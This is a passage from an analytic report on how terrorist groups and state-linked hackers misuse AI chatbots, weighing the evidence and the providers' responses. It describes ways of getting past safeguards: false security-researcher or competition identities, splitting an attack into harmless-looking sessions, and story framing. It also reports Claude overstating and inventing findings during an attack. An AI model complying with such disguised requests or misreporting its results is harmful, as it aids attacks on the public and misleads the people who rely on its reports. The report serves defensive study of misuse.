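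Juelich described this to the Washington Examiner as an "operational assistant", a tool for whatever question came up (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026). Some of the former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but they reported only conventional uses.

The military value of these answers is uncertain. One former ISWAP member recalled that the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60. With AI's help, he said, they learned that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. The idea that a small, well-coordinated force can do better than a large one is old and easy to find. The commanders may have acted on it because of a chatbot's answers, but heavy losses might also have led them to do so.

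### How reliable the accounts are

Premium Times reviewed the whole study and found that many of its central claims had no independent verification. The study contains no forensic evidence, platform records or technical data linking Boko Haram to the chatbots. Juelich acknowledges that she couldn't corroborate several claims because the group is secretive and its active members are hard to reach.

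The interviewees were recalling events from one to three years earlier. People are more likely to remember a foreigner with a projector, or a rule that kept ordinary fighters off the laptops, than exactly what they typed, which version of a chatbot they used, or whether its reply was complete. The testimony is therefore better evidence of how the factions organised their use of AI than of how well any particular safeguard worked.

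Juelich could only interview people who had left the group and were willing to talk. Commanders and specialists were the most likely to have had access to AI, so they can describe the units well, but their accounts are a poor basis for estimating how common AI was across the group. The interviews can't show what share of attacks involved a chatbot.

Defectors may also distort their accounts. A former commander might credit foreign trainers and chatbots with skills that were his own, particularly because Nigeria offers rehabilitation to eligible former fighters. He might also exaggerate to keep a researcher interested. But a defector who wanted to look harmless would be unlikely to volunteer that he had asked a chatbot about explosives.

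The study is more credible because members of two rival factions, who said they had learned from different people, described similar units and training. They could have heard each other's stories after leaving, but it seems more likely that both factions used these practices than that the interviewees made them up. Graig Klein, who studies international terrorism at Leiden University, said the interviews supported the early findings of his own research on jihadists' use of AI.

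Chat logs could settle much of what the interviews leave open. They would show the request, the refusal, the next attempt and the answer, and a specialist could then check whether the answer was correct. Providers may have such logs, and there may be copies on any laptops the army has captured. Without them, the claim that trained commanders regularly got past safeguards is credible but unconfirmed.

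Even with logs, the findings would describe the models of 2023 and 2024, which have since been replaced. Juelich did not assess whether the same tactics would work against the latest safeguards, and some of the methods the trainers taught have probably stopped working. The trainers' continuing support would matter more than those methods, because it gave the units a way to replace any that failed.

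### What the group would have done without AI

Juelich recorded that former Boko Haram members believed AI had made them more effective. Whether chatbots made the group more dangerous depends on what its members would have done without them. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it enabled any attacks that could not have happened otherwise.

Their belief deserves some weight, since they had fought both with and without chatbots, but it isn't a measurement. One former member said of AI, "We believe it knows everything", and someone with that much faith in a tool may credit it with improvements that had other causes.

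Boko Haram was deadly long before 2023, and its members could already learn from experience, manuals and foreign fighters. If the group had chatbots, it also had internet access, and a web search would have answered some of its questions. The chatbots' effect is especially hard to estimate from testimony because they arrived together with the foreign trainers. Those trainers came from networks that had long passed on weapons skills and tactics, so a faction that started to fight better after their visits may have been benefiting from their military advice.

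A chatbot could still plausibly have added something, because trainers eventually go home and members can't ask a manual questions. Juelich told Al Jazeera that members could tell a chatbot which materials they had and ask again when they ran into problems, so the advice fitted their situation. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander told her. "AI gives you accuracy." If a chatbot replaced dangerous experiments with correct advice, the group would have lost fewer specialists and learned faster, but relying on wrong advice could have been as dangerous as experimenting.

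*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found limited evidence that AI significantly improves what terrorists can do. It argued that terrorists have historically preferred technologies that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Chatbots are cheap, accessible and adaptable, so that argument doesn't clearly count against them. Their weak point is reliability, and the interviews contain little information about it.

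*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that the effects of AI would probably be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Klein called AI a force multiplier, meaning it improves what groups can already do and is less likely to produce new kinds of attack. Juelich's findings fit both descriptions. She disagrees with the sceptics mainly about how far adoption has gone and how much small improvements matter.

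She developed that point in her December 2026 article, a longer extract of which appeared in Homeland Security Newswire. She argued that questions that look harmless individually can together help an organisation run its violence more effectively, and that the gains can add up to new capabilities. Her example was drones, since former members said that AI had been important in learning to weaponise them. She also cited tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the dangerous capabilities of the company's models. The team found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that had previously required scarce experts.

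The drone testimony is the best evidence for her argument, because it concerns something the group had to learn. It doesn't show that the group would have failed without a chatbot, especially since drone knowledge was already spreading through jihadist networks. The red team's tests show what a model can do under the company's own conditions, and Boko Haram may have got far less out of the products it used. A controlled study could estimate how much more a chatbot helps than other sources do, but ethics and secrecy would prevent researchers from testing the most relevant problems.

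### How the providers replied

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its policies prohibit terrorist activity and that it designs its systems to refuse requests for help with weapons or violence. It said that when it finds misuse, it can close the account and any others linked to it, and can involve the police. Closing linked accounts is relevant to a unit that keeps spares, but OpenAI was describing what it can do in general. In its statement, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that Boko Haram had used ChatGPT.

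Anthropic gave a similar answer, citing automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams, and partnerships with outside organisations. A spokesperson said that its safeguards "are built to refuse dangerous requests", including those about attack planning and explosives. This is consistent with the accounts of the former members, who agreed that chatbots refused such requests but claimed to have got answers anyway.

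Google was the only one of the three to dispute the substance, replying that the responses were not specific or detailed enough to result in misuse. This argument about uplift could be correct. But the study contains only recollections of the answers, not transcripts, and recollections are usually vaguer than the original text. The lack of transcripts weakens Google's conclusion as much as it weakens the claim that the answers worked.

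The providers are best placed to fill this gap because they can search their own records, but the search would be difficult. The trainers had supplied software that conceals a user's location, and users gave false reasons for their requests, so the accounts may look like those of ordinary customers. A provider that finds no such accounts may have missed them.

### What Juelich recommends

The July study mainly reported findings, and Juelich wrote that specific policy implications were beyond its scope. In the accompanying statement, however, she said that "a safeguard is only a safeguard if it survives contact with the real threat" and urged governments, companies and researchers to share evidence sooner and test AI systems against trained groups.

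Unlike in most existing tests, the testers would share methods, receive coaching, try again after refusals and move between accounts, as the former members said they had done. A provider could then find out whether its enforcement team connects a new account to one it has just closed, which a test of a single conversation can't reveal. The results would depend on how realistic the coaching was, which supports her further proposal that developers involve conflict and terrorism researchers in their safety assessments. Technical testers may know how a model fails without knowing how an armed group makes decisions or who in it gets to ask the questions.

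Juelich also wants companies and governments to pay more attention to ordinary military uses. Much of the debate about AI and terrorism concerns chemical and biological weapons, but her interviewees mostly described logistics, communications, tactics and repairs. GNET (2026) similarly criticizes AI companies for concentrating their risk assessments on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and for paying too little attention to terrorists' use of AI. One argument for the companies' priorities is that a single biological attack could kill far more people than many improved raids. Refusing more questions about repairs and logistics would also turn away many honest users, so providers would have to rely more on account histories.

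The July findings raised questions for governments that intelligence agencies are better equipped to answer than academics: how far the practice has spread, which groups have received training, and what they could do with more capable models. In a December article, Juelich went beyond the limits she had set for the study and proposed steps for governments and technology companies. The article appeared two weeks after GAO published its covert tests, which she took as a sign that the US government was slowly recognising the danger. She conceded that the known cases had not reached the level of mass-casualty attacks, but argued that they still should not be dismissed as ordinary dual-use.

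Sharing evidence is difficult because those who hold it have reasons to keep it private. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where government officials with security clearance and representatives of AI companies could combine what they know. Companies can see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies have classified reports, and researchers such as Juelich have interviews. Hersman told the Washington Examiner that the interviews alone were "not perfect" but could become very valuable when combined with other information. The centre could also test models in secret to avoid publishing results that help attackers.

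A centre of this kind would probably include only providers its host government trusts. A Chinese company makes DeepSeek, one of the six chatbots the former members named. Chow (2026) reported in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that the study had prompted calls for the United States and China to act on terrorists' misuse of chatbots.

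## Advice on chatbots among Islamic State supporters online

Most Islamic State supporters get technical advice from what other supporters publish in magazines, on chat servers and in messaging channels, rather than from trainers like those who visited Boko Haram's camps. Supporters have discussed AI in these outlets since December 2022, offering advice on making propaganda, avoiding identification and getting past chatbots' refusals. Only the advice on refusals teaches people to jailbreak a chatbot, and researchers have documented much less of it than of the rest.

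Learning to generate a fake newsreader doesn't teach a supporter how to get bomb-making instructions from a chatbot that refuses to give them.

### The first posts about ChatGPT

On 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user of a chat server run by Islamic State wrote that he had asked ChatGPT how best to "establish the Caliphate". The user, who posted often and had a large following, shared what he said was ChatGPT's full reply and called the software "smarter than most activists". The Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), which monitors jihadist channels, describes the post in *Can Jihadis Exploit Artificial Intelligence?*

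The executive director of MEMRI summarised the reply in a Newsweek article. The reply included steps for mobilising a core group of supporters, developing a political programme, winning over "the Muslim community", taking control of territory and setting up institutions.

The steps in the summary include no method of attack and would suit almost any movement that wanted to found a state. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, therefore goes too far in presenting this case as an example of AI recommending new types of attack. The user mentioned no refusal, so he had nothing to bypass. His post advertised the tool but gave no advice on how to use it.

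Later that month, several other supporters discussed another AI app on the server. One couldn't sign in, guessed that too many people were using it, and asked the original poster whether he had tested it further. He thought the technology "could be used to help the brothers". Another said he had opened an account a few weeks earlier and was amazed every day by what the program could do.

On the same server in March 2023, a security-tips channel's author claimed that many hackers were starting to use ChatGPT to build malware and fake websites, according to MEMRI's *ISIS Supporters Chatter About Hackers Using ChatGPT To Build Malware* (2023). He predicted "a very special year for hackers" but did not explain how supporters could get such help themselves.

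### Advice on propaganda

Supporters made AI propaganda on their own before any appeared in Islamic State's private channels. Borgonovo (2024), in *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts*, dates the change to March 2024, when a user posted an AI-generated video to the chat server after attackers killed more than 130 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. Supporters circulated a bulletin in which a fake Arabic-speaking newsreader presented the killings as part of the group's wider war, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State Are Both Adopting AI*.

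Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, Khorasan Province, soon did the same. GNET reports that the branch used AI tools in May 2024 to produce a bulletin claiming responsibility for an attack on a market in Bamiyan. Supporters on the server also used AI to translate propaganda.

Much of this work requires no jailbreak. A chatbot may refuse to write a speech praising a massacre, but a supporter who already has the speech only needs to translate it or generate a voice or face to deliver it, using software that ordinary broadcasters also use.

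CREST also cites a March 2025 video, in which a digital avatar gave instructions for making a bomb, as a case of AI helping with attacks. AI produced the avatar, but that is not evidence that a chatbot supplied the instructions. The video's maker could have taken them from an old manual.

Some posts encourage supporters to use AI but say little about what to use it for. In November 2025, someone on a pro-Islamic State website urged others to make AI part of their operations and wrote that "one of the best things about AI is how easy it is to use". Fortune (2025), which reported the post, said militant groups were experimenting with AI without being sure what to do with it.

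In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticise the habit of treating extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology. Activity on this chat server gives their criticism some support. The first AI-made video that Borgonovo found there appeared fifteen months after the first post about ChatGPT, although supporters elsewhere had moved faster.

### Advice on avoiding identification

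Islamic State supporters were giving each other security advice long before chatbots existed, and they later extended it to AI. In April 2023, an outlet on the server shared an ordinary security warning, an article about a fake ChatGPT browser extension that took over people's Facebook accounts, according to MEMRI's *Pro-ISIS Outlet Shares Article* (2023).

In April 2025 a media group that supports Islamic State but isn't one of its official institutions shared a fuller guide to AI tools on the server. According to GNET, the guide also covered the tools' risks, particularly to security and privacy. GNET also found that jihadist channels on the messaging app Telegram have published series of lessons on encryption, data safety and AI-powered surveillance.

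The Khorasan Province has two publications that deal with technology. One is a technical bulletin meant mainly for members and sympathisers. According to GNET, it offers guidance on avoiding online surveillance and keeping extremist material from being taken down. The other is *Voice of Khorasan*, an English-language magazine that covers a much broader range of subjects. It has covered technology only occasionally, most prominently in a special edition on AI.

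In early 2026, Politico drew attention to the magazine *Voice of Khorasan* when it reported that Islamic State was teaching recruits to use AI "responsibly". According to Small Wars Journal's *ISIS-K and AI* (2026), which summarises the report, the magazine's writers encouraged supporters to use chatbots for research and propaganda, but warned them not to disclose information that could expose them. Ommcom News, an Indian outlet, describes similar articles and quotes intelligence officials who said that the magazine's recent messages had largely been about how to avoid being tracked.

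Chatbots would be most likely to refuse readers who use them for research. They will usually answer a supporter's questions about history or translation but should refuse questions about explosives, however well he has hidden his name.

Privacy advice can still weaken the third layer of protection, the provider's action against accounts. A provider that can't tell who holds an account will find it harder to link that account to one it has already closed, or to give the police a useful name.

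### Advice on getting past refusals

Evidence that supporters teach each other to jailbreak chatbots is more recent and more limited. GNET found Islamic State supporters on the chat server discussing "dark" language models, a loose term for models altered or sold to answer without restrictions, and asking for advice on using them. This is close to jailbreaking, although such models need no jailbreak. The requests for advice suggest that at least some supporters found them hard to use.

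Al Jazeera reported in September 2026 that researchers at Tech Against Terrorism had found Islamic State supporters using online forums to exchange information about attempts to get past AI safeguards, according to N1's *Kako teroristi koriste umjetnu inteligenciju za izgradnju bombi*, a Croatian summary. On one extremist forum, users discussed how to obtain information about weapons and get around the protections.

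This is good evidence that some supporters wanted weapons information from chatbots and knew they would have to overcome refusals to get it. It is much weaker evidence that they succeeded, because N1's summary describes an exchange of information about attempts, which may have failed. A person who posts a method may be repeating something he read elsewhere, or may count a long, confident and wrong answer as a success. To verify his claim, a tester would have to try the method on the same version of the model and have a specialist check the answer.

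It is also unclear who the users are. Someone who discusses weapons on a pro-Islamic State forum could be planning an attack, showing off, or working for an intelligence service. The discussion alone doesn't show which, or whether anyone acted on it.

Enikos' *«Ρώτα το Grok»* (2026), a Greek summary, shows that Al Jazeera combined its own material with testimony from former Boko Haram members. Both show jihadists taking an interest in bypassing safeguards, but one does not confirm the other. The former commanders described learning from trainers in person, and nothing in the summaries connects them to the forum.

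Other extremists provide clearer examples of people teaching each other to manage chatbots and content filters. GNET documented "sovereign citizens", who deny that the state has authority over them, sharing prompts and links to conversations on X and Telegram. They worked together on ways to get the replies they wanted and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. According to CREST's summary of research by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), far-right users of Reddit, Telegram, X and 4chan shared ways to make hateful but lawful AI content that moderators wouldn't flag. Some described their own bans so that others would know where the limits were.

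These groups mostly wanted political or legal content, and getting a chatbot to produce an offensive picture is different from getting it to explain a weapon. But they show that people with a shared aim and an open channel can teach each other to get past the filters by comparing their failures, without a training camp or an organisation.

### How written advice compares with coaching

Written advice reaches many more people than a training session in a Boko Haram camp, which could reach a few dozen at most. The magazine *Voice of Khorasan* published 46 issues in four years, and its publisher produces propaganda in many languages, according to ICCT's *Four Years of Voice of Khurasan* (2026).

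Other supporters then spread the material further. ISD's *Coordinating Through Chaos* (2026), a study of Islamic State's online networks, describes influencers who share content from official and unofficial outlets and simplify the group's ideas for a wider audience. Simplifying an ideological message may make it more persuasive, but technical advice can become useless if a step is left out, and someone who passes it on without understanding it won't notice the omission.

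MEMRI's *Pro-ISIS User Criticizes Outlets Dedicated To Providing Information Security Tips* (2023) reports that in January 2023 a user of the chat server complained that accounts devoted to security tips gave supporters too little specific information and drifted into other subjects. A coach can avoid both problems by asking what a student is trying to do and covering only that.

Written jailbreak advice probably also goes out of date faster than advice from a trainer, who can stop teaching a method that fails. For example, translating harmful requests into languages with little training data worked well in 2023 but had mostly stopped working by the time Marx and Dunaiski tested newer models. A 2023 guide based on that weakness would now mislead its readers, and old copies would keep circulating uncorrected.

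Publishing a method can also make it stop working sooner, because providers can read it too, whereas a lesson in a camp leaves them no text to study. Advice on privacy should stay useful longer than advice on getting around refusals, since most of it doesn't depend on how a particular model was trained. General ideas about why refusals fail should also outlast any particular wording, but readers have to work out how to apply them.

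Online channels are also easier for outsiders to watch than training camps. Islamic State's supporters run their own chat server, partly so that no company can remove what they post, but MEMRI has still been reporting posts from it within days. About three years passed between the first camp training and Juelich's study of it.

Supporters know that strangers may be reading or posting in their channels. In January 2024, a user of the server warned others not to trust technical guidance from anonymous jihadists. The user, who had earlier claimed to have worked for Islamic State's media operation in Raqqa, the group's former capital in Syria, recommended scientific publications in English instead and said that the group's enemies knew more about the subject (MEMRI, 2024). Militants linked to al-Qaeda have worried that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) could be used to infiltrate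 or manipulate their discussions, according to The Independent (Uganda) (2026).

This distrust makes even correct written advice less useful, because a reader can't easily tell a sound method from one that police planted to identify whoever tries it. The commanders in the camps had met their trainers and could judge them in person, though a captured trainer could expose every student he had taught.

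The biggest advantage of coaching over a magazine article is help after a failed attempt. If a chatbot refused a request, the trained Boko Haram units could ask their contacts abroad why it had refused and what to try next.

A forum can offer some of the same help. As early as January 2023, according to MEMRI, a user of the chat server who said he was a software developer urged supporters to learn programming and offered to guide anyone who needed it. The supporters who asked about "dark" models were looking for similar help. Much of the Boko Haram trainers' later support must have been remote too, since they advised their students from abroad. Having an experienced person answer when an attempt fails, then, matters most, and an online forum can provide that to people who will never visit a camp. But to get useful help, a supporter has to describe what he asked and how the chatbot replied,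 and everyone else on the forum, including any researcher or police officer, can read it.

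## Hackers who presented themselves as security professionals

Companies pay security professionals called penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. A tester needs much the same help from a chatbot as a criminal does, so the job is an unusually plausible cover for a hacker. Groups that Anthropic and Google linked to governments have used it. Unlike with the Boko Haram testimony, the providers have the chat logs, but outsiders mostly have to take the providers' word for what the logs contain.

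### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes software and can run commands on a computer. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. They targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

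The operators first had to overcome Claude's training to refuse harmful work. They claimed to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive tests. In a shorter account, Anthropic says instead that the operators told Claude it was an employee of such a firm.

The operators had also built a framework, a program that ran Claude Code automatically. It split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. The framework kept track of the attack and combined results from many sessions, so no instance needed the full plan. If part of a task still looked suspicious, the claim of a defensive test could explain it.

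Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but not which safeguard raised the alarm or how long the campaign had been running. The pace may have helped. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The shorter account first said "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected the next day.)

Over the following ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The bans stopped the hackers from using Claude through those accounts, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

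### What critics doubted

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people were needed at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign. It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention, but many security researchers were unconvinced.

In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would give attackers what they wanted "90% of the time" when other users got flattery and stonewalling. But Anthropic's figure is the share of the work Claude did, not the share of requests it accepted. Anthropic did not publish the acceptance rate, which could be much lower.

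Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the operation more modestly in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that people did the hardest part, building the framework, and that the operation was "not fully automatic". He also estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. His description is compatible with the published figure because Anthropic estimated that figure from the pace and volume of activity during the attacks, which would leave out most of the work of building the framework.

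People also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17 percent of targets and said this could reflect either good defences or the limits of the AI. Ars Technica asked whether the hackers would have succeeded more often with traditional methods. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much Claude helped, although saving the labour of several skilled people would be valuable even at a low success rate.

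Critics also complained that the report lacked technical evidence. Reports on hacking groups usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as web addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own networks, but Anthropic's had none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it contained nothing defenders could act on and that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". The Stack, a technology news site, contrasted it with a report the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier, which described suspected Chinese hackers' use of AI and included such indicators.

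Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. This answers the complaint that defenders got no help, at least for the organizations that received them, but it doesn't let anyone else verify the account. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but said defenders still didn't know how often people had intervened or which tasks AI had really accelerated.

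Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open-weight models, and Anthropic used its report to argue that defenders needed AI such as Claude. Both companies therefore had interests at stake, but those interests don't establish whether Anthropic's account is accurate.

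The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese state operations, and targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model over a private one, and suggested they may have wanted to be noticed. SC Media pointed out that no government had publicly confirmed the attribution. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China does not support hacking.

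The critics mostly questioned Claude's autonomy and the report's usefulness, not whether the hackers had bypassed its safeguards. But Anthropic did not publish the hackers' exchanges with Claude, so outsiders can't tell how much the false identity contributed compared with dividing the work into separate tasks.

A later case suggests dividing the work can matter a lot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian hacker who developed malware through free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the hacker spread the work over smaller, later sessions. Anthropic gives no success rate for the divided requests, so the size of the effect is unknown. The report does include indicators of compromise for several cases, which partly addresses the earlier criticism.

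### A competition player and a student

The effect of a false identity is clearer in a similar case reported by Google, because the chatbot refused at first. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that someone had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which players practise attacks on systems set up for the purpose, and Gemini supplied information that could help someone attack the system.

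The hacker apparently learned from this success and, Google reported, kept using the competition story for several weeks. The hacker had turned to the story after a single refusal, and it worked repeatedly. Google does not say whether any of the answers led to a successful break-in, so the case is good evidence of a jailbreak but weak evidence of harm.

The Iranian state-sponsored group MuddyWater also met refusals while using Gemini to develop malware. Its members claimed at different times to be a student finishing a university project and someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. When they then asked for help with a script, they mistakenly left in it an encryption key and the address of a server they used to control their malware. Google used this information to disrupt their wider campaign.

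In both cases, Google disabled the hackers' accounts and other assets, and strengthened its classifiers and the model. It also conceded that questions like the ones the supposed competitor asked would be harmless if a real competitor asked them.

### Rocket software in Yemen

Anthropic's 2026 report also covers people who hid the purpose of engineering work. One cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for a rocket and was also working on longer-range missiles. Press accounts have attributed the project to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. The location makes that plausible, but Anthropic did not name the group.

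The cell ran several instances of Claude at once and gave them different jobs. Safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. Members of the cell hid their goals and what products the software was for, and they split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the full intent. GTG-1002 had divided its attacks in much the same way, though Anthropic does not report that the Yemeni cell claimed to be security professionals or anyone else.

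The cell test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the cell's members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that they had put a working weapon into service, and it banned the accounts. By then, the cell had built simulation software that it could keep using without Claude.

A China-based user with a different weapons project did pose as a manufacturer in the US defence industry. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers aimed at weapons development and high-yield explosives.

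### Why providers can't refuse everyone

A provider could stop hackers from posing as defenders by refusing all requests for help with attacks, but this might hurt defenders more than attackers. Security teams would lose the same help, and they have to study malware to remove it and often need to confirm that a weakness is real before a company will pay to fix it. Attackers could still turn to open-weight models or another provider.

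Anthropic made a version of this argument when it disclosed GTG-1002, saying that the abilities the hackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for defence. Its investigators had used Claude to analyse the case data. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in saying this, but the behaviour of security researchers supports it. Many use these tools and complained when safeguards got in the way.

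PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in early April that Claude Code had begun to block researchers' work that it had allowed days before. One of them, Tim Becker, got the same error each time he tried to resume an existing project. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with new classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity content. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, described a block during an analysis of a worm, a self-spreading malicious program, that targeted Claude Code.

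### Access for verified defenders

The main response is to keep the strictest safeguards for the general public and relax some of them for people who can prove, with evidence from outside the conversation, that they do security work.

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added higher levels for people willing to give more proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By May there were three levels: an ordinary model, the same model with fewer restrictions for verified defenders, and a more permissive version for jobs such as authorised penetration testing. CyberScoop reported that the permissive version required stronger identity checks and closer oversight of accounts.

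Pipeline reported that OpenAI's cybersecurity service, Daybreak, later split access into Daybreak Blue, for a broad range of defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for more closely governed work such as penetration testing. OpenAI also lets approved security companies use the models on behalf of their customers, who do not get direct access. The controls can include identity verification, logging, human oversight and a defined scope for each test. Unlike an identity check, a defined scope lets a supervisor notice when a real professional starts working on a system that nobody has authorised them to test.

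Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. In mid-2026 it was free and had one level of access, which users had to apply for. By October Anthropic had divided it into three tiers, covering its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Organisations on its enterprise plan or developer platform can apply for any tier, while individual subscribers and small teams are eligible for one called Defense Access.

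People outside the programme can still use Claude to review code, fix known problems and look for weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt other security work, including malware analysis. Verification doesn't remove every restriction either. In an email to a customer in September, Anthropic (2026) said that it would continue to block ransomware development whatever the user's status. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

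These checks should stop a hacker who only claims to work for a security firm. They are less useful against someone who actually works for one or has a record in the field. One criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. A member of a Chinese-speaking espionage group had been an intern at a security company.

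A hacker who targeted European political organisations worked for a month entirely with stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. A key stolen from a verified organisation might also carry that organisation's extra permissions. Anthropic reports attempts to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes, but the one group whose attempts it describes in detail tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model and failed.

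### What verification costs legitimate users

Honest users have to apply, wait and sometimes dispute mistakes. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton described being blocked and getting approval a few days after applying. The delay may not matter for planned research, but it could matter a great deal to someone responding to an attack. Approved users can still run into false alarms, which Anthropic asks them to report through a form so its staff can review the block.

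Applicants may also have to give up some privacy. In April 2026, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from storing their data. According to Anthropic, the mid-2026 version of the programme still required data retention. A security firm that has promised its clients not to leave their data with outside companies may therefore have to choose between that promise and the tool. Anthropic needs records to monitor work that has been split into parts. In one case in its 2026 report, a platform gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and used a service without data retention to hide the content of the virologists' requests.

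Small organisations may find the process hardest, because they have fewer staff to handle applications and may not have a recognised security team. To lower the financial barrier, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reported that the company would give priority to defenders with limited resources, including those at water systems, local governments and community banks. These defenders will still need additional verification for the most sensitive capabilities.

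## A benchmark of terrorist requests put to 27 models

Google's account of the hacker who posed as a competition player shows that claiming a false purpose worked repeatedly on one chatbot, but not how often the trick works in general. Tech Against Terrorism tested this with its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which puts the same requests to many models and varies only the stated purpose. The organisation published a pilot covering 27 models on 1 July 2026 and a larger second round on 9 October.

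The group thought nobody was testing properly for terrorist misuse. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), Western governments were pressing developers to submit models for security review before release, but those reviews mainly covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Developers run some tests of their own. GNET looked at system cards, the documents where developers describe how they tested a model, and found that OpenAI had a test category for extremism and that Anthropic had used extremism as a scenario for testers. Neither company defined extremism, so outsiders can't compare the results. GNET found nothing similar in Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

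Tech Against Terrorism called its benchmark the first built specifically for terrorist and violent extremist misuse, which is true only in a narrow sense. *XGUARD* (2025) had already introduced 3,840 prompts to test whether models would produce extremist content, and a scale to rate how dangerous each reply was. Two years before that, a team based mainly in Israel had tested chatbots with requests that extremists were likely to make.

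### An earlier test, from 2023

Gabriel Weimann, who studies terrorism and the media at Reichman University, and five colleagues ran their experiment in July and August 2023 and published it in January 2024. They collected 49 jailbreaks from public sources and kept eight that were short and easy to find, because they thought an extremist would prefer those. They wrote requests in five categories, including recruitment and attack planning. Each category had one direct request and one that sought the same help through a story or hypothetical situation.

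The team put these ten requests to five chatbots, five times with each jailbreak, which produced 2,000 replies. The same requests without a jailbreak produced another 250. The team used new accounts so that earlier conversations wouldn't affect the replies.

The chatbots gave a relevant answer half the time. Adding a jailbreak barely changed the overall success rate, which was 50 percent with one and 49 percent without. Indirect requests succeeded 65 percent of the time and direct ones 35 percent. Disguising a request as a story is also a jailbreak, so the results suggest that a simple disguise worked better than jailbreak text copied from the internet.

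That gap is probably overstated, because the researchers tested their indirect requests beforehand and discarded those that got no response, but didn't do the same with the direct requests. They also counted any relevant answer as a success, however vague, and one of their requests was a first-aid question that many people might ask innocently, so the 50 percent figure is a poor measure of danger.

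ChatGPT-4, Nova and Perplexity all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, but the requests had success rates of 38, 54 and 75 percent, respectively. Some chatbots could search the web, which may explain part of the difference. The rest presumably came from the safeguards and instructions each company had added to the model.

### How the July pilot worked

Tech Against Terrorism listed about 150 ways AI could help terrorists (its own accounts give both 151 and 152) and drew its prompts from real terrorist uses. The pilot covered 26 of the listed ways. The testers wrote three versions of each request: in one the user stated a wish to cause harm, in another the user gave no harmful purpose, and in the third the user claimed to be a researcher.

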